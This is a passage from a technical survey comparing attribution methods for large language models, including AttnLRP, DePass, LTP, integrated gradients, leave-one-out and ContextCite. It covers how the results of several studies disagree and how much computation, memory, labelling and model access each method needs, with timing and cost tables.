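AttnLRP also beat LRP with frozen attention in Chen and colleagues' deletion test and in four of the six models that Arras and colleagues tested. The exceptions were the two GPT-2 models. The two studies therefore disagree on GPT-2 small, where AttnLRP did better in the deletion test and frozen attention did better at finding the subject. For BERT, frozen attention sometimes matched leave-one-out better in the results of You and colleagues, which is another reason not to assume that AttnLRP is always better.

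LTP's lead over DePass fits the same pattern, but the two methods also divide each neuron's output differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lead comes from attention.

Results for gradient methods are less consistent. Integrated gradients beat input×gradient in all 12 of Jantsch and colleagues' combinations, and input×gradient was close to random on GPT-2 small in the subject–verb test. But Huang and Chan found the two methods almost equal, with input×gradient among the top three for sufficiency in both models. Their test needs scores between 0 and 1, so it does not use the signs that distinguish support from opposition.

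Most of these winning methods also come from the team that ran the test. DePass, LTP, UNPACK and Grad-ELLM each led at least one comparison by their own developers. In Arras and colleagues' study, however, another team's method, ALTI-Logit, came first on GPT-2, ahead of AttnLRP, which two of the researchers had helped develop. Developers also choose the settings for the methods they compare against. Huang and Chan ran integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed for an accurate total.

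## The cost in computation, memory, labels and access

The methods differ in how much computation they need. Some also need labelled examples, a lot of memory, or access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial interface usually don't have.

### Counting runs

A single forward run over a prompt and its response gives the probability of every response token, because each position predicts the next token. A backward run starts from one number. That number can be the log-probability of the whole response, but explaining each response token separately takes a backward run per token. For a prompt of N tokens and a response of T tokens, the counts are:

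| Method | One target | Each response token separately |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, input×gradient, relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, T backward |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | m forward, m × T backward |
| DePass | 1 forward, up to N parts per position | 1 forward, up to N + T parts per position |
| Leave-one-out by prompt token | N + 1 forward | N + 1 forward |
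| ContextCite, k random deletions | k forward | k forward |
| Probe, once trained | 1 forward | 1 forward |

Arras and colleagues count two forward runs for ALTI-Logit to explain one target. The first saves the model's internal states, and the second computes the contributions.

Huang and Chan measured the average time to explain one film review, in seconds:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
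|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Input×gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Reading attention weights takes one forward pass. Saliency also needs a backward pass, which roughly doubled the time on Llama. Integrated gradients took 10 to 11 times as long as saliency rather than the expected 16, perhaps because the software processed several steps together. ReAGent and Value Zeroing were slowest because they change tokens and rerun the model many times. Leave-one-out by token also requires many runs.

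### Why one pass can cost as much as hundreds

DePass also makes a single forward pass, but that pass does far more work than an ordinary one. An ordinary run carries one vector per position, while DePass carries up to N. The vectors of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 entries, and each entry takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, so the parts need

100 × 100 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 82 MB for 100 tokens

1,000 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8.2 GB for 1,000 tokens

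This is the memory for one layer, and DePass can discard it after computing the next. Each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and DePass gives every part a share of each neuron's output. Storing all the shares at once takes another 220 MB for 100 tokens and 22 GB for 1,000. Including the layer memory above and the model's 13.5 GB of weights, the total for 1,000 tokens is about 44 GB, which would nearly fill one of the 48 GB A6000 graphics cards that Hong and colleagues used.

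Careful code can reduce the memory needed. Later tokens contribute nothing to earlier positions, so skipping them halves the number of parts. The MLP processes each position separately, so the code can also compute the shares one position at a time, which needs only 22 MB for 1,000 tokens.

The extra memory is minimal for a prompt such as "The capital of France is", whose parts take 0.3 MB, but not for a long document. Hong and colleagues describe it as minimal, but they also list as a limitation that the parts must be processed in groups, one after another, when memory runs out.

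The amount of arithmetic grows too. Every part has to pass through the value and output matrices of the attention heads and through the MLP's input and output weights. If the softmax uses one of each neuron's two sets of input weights, these matrices hold about 60% of the weights in Llama-2-7B. Splitting by N tokens therefore adds about as much arithmetic as 0.6 × N ordinary runs. The table estimates the total for one target, counting an ordinary forward run as 1 and leaving out the relatively small cost of computing attention weights:

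| Method | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency or relevance propagation | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 100 |
| DePass, split by token | 60 | 600 |
| Leave-one-out by token | 101 | 1,001 |

Skipping later tokens would halve the figures for DePass, and reusing saved keys and values would roughly halve those for leave-one-out. DePass may still be much faster than leave-one-out on short prompts, because one large calculation uses a graphics card more efficiently than many small ones.

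### Processing the parts in groups

The number of parts depends on what the user wants to score. Splitting one layer of Llama-2-7B by attention head gives 33 parts per position (32 heads and the rest of the residual stream), which take 270 MB of memory for 1,000 tokens. Splitting it by neuron gives 11,009 parts per position, which take 90 GB for the same tokens.

Processing the 11,009 parts in groups of 1,000 would take 12 passes. This would reduce the memory for the parts to about 8 GB, but each pass would have to read the model's weights again and repeat the fixed overhead.

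Grouping is harder with the softmax because each neuron's shares depend on all the parts at that position. The code has to combine the sums from all the groups at every layer before it can compute the shares. Merging everything outside the current group into a single part would be simpler, but it would change the scores. The line through the origin avoids this problem because each part's credit depends only on that part and the neuron's known total input.

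UNPACK starts from one ordinary forward run, but then has to calculate how strongly each component affects the attention scores in later layers. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of these calculations is proportional to L² × H × N, for N tokens and L layers with H heads each. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads and GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so Llama-2-7B needs about 19 times as many calculations per token. Its vectors are also longer, which makes each calculation slower. Processing one source layer at a time keeps memory use proportional to L instead of L².

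Listing the paths through the network takes even more computation, because the number of paths multiplies at every layer. Chen and colleagues drop any path with a credit below 0.001, so the list can miss weak paths. This cutoff does not affect their token scores.

### Measured times for DePass

Hong and colleagues timed DePass on the neurons of one middle layer and compared it with ablation, which switches off one neuron at a time and reruns the model:

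| Model | Neurons | DePass | Ablation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11,008 | 7.22 s | 321.04 s | 44 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8,192 | 2.91 s | 234.77 s | 81 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8,192 | 2.23 s | 134.76 s | 60 times |

The paper calls this a reduction of "up to two orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 100. Ablation is also the slowest alternative, at about 29 milliseconds per neuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat. If each neuron had its own run, batching the runs would have narrowed the gap.

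The timing did not include a gradient method. Attribution patching, which is one, needs only one backward run to score the neurons of every layer, whereas DePass has to start again at each layer. If the time for the middle layer is typical, scoring all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat would take nearly four minutes per prompt with DePass and almost three hours with ablation. Based on Huang and Chan's timings, a forward and backward run on a model of this size probably takes about a second.

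Jantsch and colleagues timed DePass against LTP, which needs only one forward and one backward run. These are the times for the long prompts of SQuAD v2.0:

| Model | Activation patching | DePass | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7,229 s | 6,987 s | 142 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,371 s | 5,452 s | 129 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7,337 s | 4,905 s | 119 s |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9,604 s | 10,809 s | 171 s |

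LTP was 41 to 63 times faster than DePass here, but only 2 to 3 times faster on the short prompts of Known_1000. We would expect this if DePass's running time grows with the number of parts and LTP's does not. The paper doesn't report how many prompts each total time covers, so the ratios are more useful than the times in seconds.

DePass was about as slow as activation patching in most of these tests, whereas Hong and colleagues found it at least 44 times faster than ablation. Batch size may explain the difference. Jantsch and colleagues gave every method the same batch size, and DePass loses much of its speed advantage if it can process only a few parts at once. It may therefore run faster for users with plenty of free memory.

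LTP needed only slightly more memory than DePass. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, peak memory was 15.6 GB for activation patching, 17.2 GB for DePass and 17.5 GB for LTP. The model's weights took up most of this memory.

A backward run needs extra memory because it uses values saved at every layer. In Llama-2-7B, saving three values per neuron takes about 2.1 MB per token, or 2.1 GB for 1,000 tokens. Software that also saves every attention weight needs another 2 GB at that length, and this additional memory quadruples when the prompt length doubles. Jantsch and colleagues warn that these saved values still make LTP demanding to run on very long prompts and very large models.

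### The cost of deleting sentences

Leave-one-out is much cheaper by sentence than by token. Li and colleagues estimate the arithmetic by assuming that a forward run takes about 2P operations per token in a model with P parameters. If a context has C sentences of t tokens each, removing one sentence at a time takes C runs of about C × t tokens:

cost of leave-one-out ≈ 2P × t × C²

Doubling the number of sentences therefore quadruples the cost. Each of ContextCite's k runs processes only about half of the sentences:

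cost of ContextCite ≈ 2P × t × k × C/2

Li and colleagues instead give ContextCite's computation as 2P × t × k², which assumes that the context has as many sentences as there are runs (k). For MuSiQue, where contexts average 93.6 sentences, ContextCite with 256 runs needs 7.5 times as much computation as ARC-JSD by their formula, but 1.4 times as much if we count only the text the model processes. By that second count, ContextCite with 32 runs needs about a sixth as much computation as ARC-JSD.

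By this count, ContextCite takes less computation than leave-one-out when the context has more than k/2 sentences, which is 16 sentences for 32 runs and 128 sentences for 256 runs.

### Labels and repeated use

A probe needs the most resources before its first use. Saving the last token's state at every layer of Llama-2-7B, as Hong and colleagues did for their truthfulness probes, takes 262 KB per prompt, or 2.6 GB for 10,000 prompts.

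Labels can take much more work. Hong and colleagues could take theirs from existing datasets, but labelling a property such as whether a reply is manipulative requires human judgment. At two minutes per reply, labelling 2,000 replies would take about 67 hours. The developer would also need to check the probe again whenever the model changed.

A trained probe adds almost no computation to running the model. It multiplies each of 4,096 numbers by a weight, while Llama-2-7B needs about 13 billion operations to process one token. For a monitor that checks a million responses, relevance propagation would roughly double the computation, and leave-one-out over 50 sentences would multiply it by about 50. A monitor can therefore use a probe on every response and run a method that needs more computation only on the responses the probe flags.

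### Many targets, few parts

Which attribution method takes the least computation also depends on how many targets the user wants to explain. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences and the response has 200 tokens. Relevance propagation takes as much computation as about 2 ordinary runs to explain one target, and about 201 to explain all 200 response tokens separately. Leave-one-out by sentence takes 41 runs in both cases, because each run gives the probabilities of all 200 tokens. As a rule, deletion takes less computation than backward runs when there are more targets than parts to delete.

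DePass can also treat each sentence as one part. With 40 sentences and the response as a 41st part, it takes about as much computation as 26 ordinary runs and needs 400 MB of memory for the parts. It can then explain any number of alternative tokens at every position, using little more than a dot product per part for each token. For rules that give the same scores forward and backward, the forward pass therefore takes less computation than the backward pass when targets greatly outnumber parts.

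### Access to the model

Gradients, relevance propagation, DePass, UNPACK and probes all require access to the model's internal values. Most also require architecture-specific code. Hong and colleagues say that supporting a new model mainly requires changes to the normalisation step and module names. Arras and colleagues adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama, but left out BERT because supporting it would have required a substantial redesign.

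Relevance propagation can run faster with simpler code. Arras and colleagues built a version of AttnLRP on ordinary gradient software and compared it with an earlier toolbox that rewrites the backward pass of every layer. Their version was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B and 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT.

Leave-one-out and ContextCite work without the weights if an interface can return the probability of a response that the user supplies. ARC-JSD needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, so an interface that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens would allow an approximation at best.

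If the interface returns only text, the user can generate several responses with and without each passage and count how often the answer appears. This is expensive and imprecise. With 20 responses per version of the prompt, testing 50 passages takes 1,020 calls, and the measured frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Explaining the response with an open model instead costs less, but the scores then describe the open model.

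The table lists methods whose cost is manageable in common situations:

| Situation | Affordable methods | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, one short prompt | All the attribution methods | Setting up the code |
| Open weights, long document, one target | Saliency, relevance propagation, deletion by passage | Saved activations for backward runs, repeated runs for deletion |
| Open weights, many targets for one prompt | DePass or deletion, by sentence | Memory for DePass, repeated runs for deletion |
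| Open weights, all heads or neurons | Attribution patching or LTP, then ablation of a sample | One backward run, plus one run per ablation |
| Open weights, little memory beyond the weights | Deletion by sentence or passage | Time |
| Internal access, one property across many prompts | A probe, with attribution for flagged cases | Labels |
| Interface that scores a supplied response | Leave-one-out by passage, ContextCite | One call per altered prompt |
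| Interface that returns only text | Deletion of a few large passages, with repeated sampling | Many calls for each passage |
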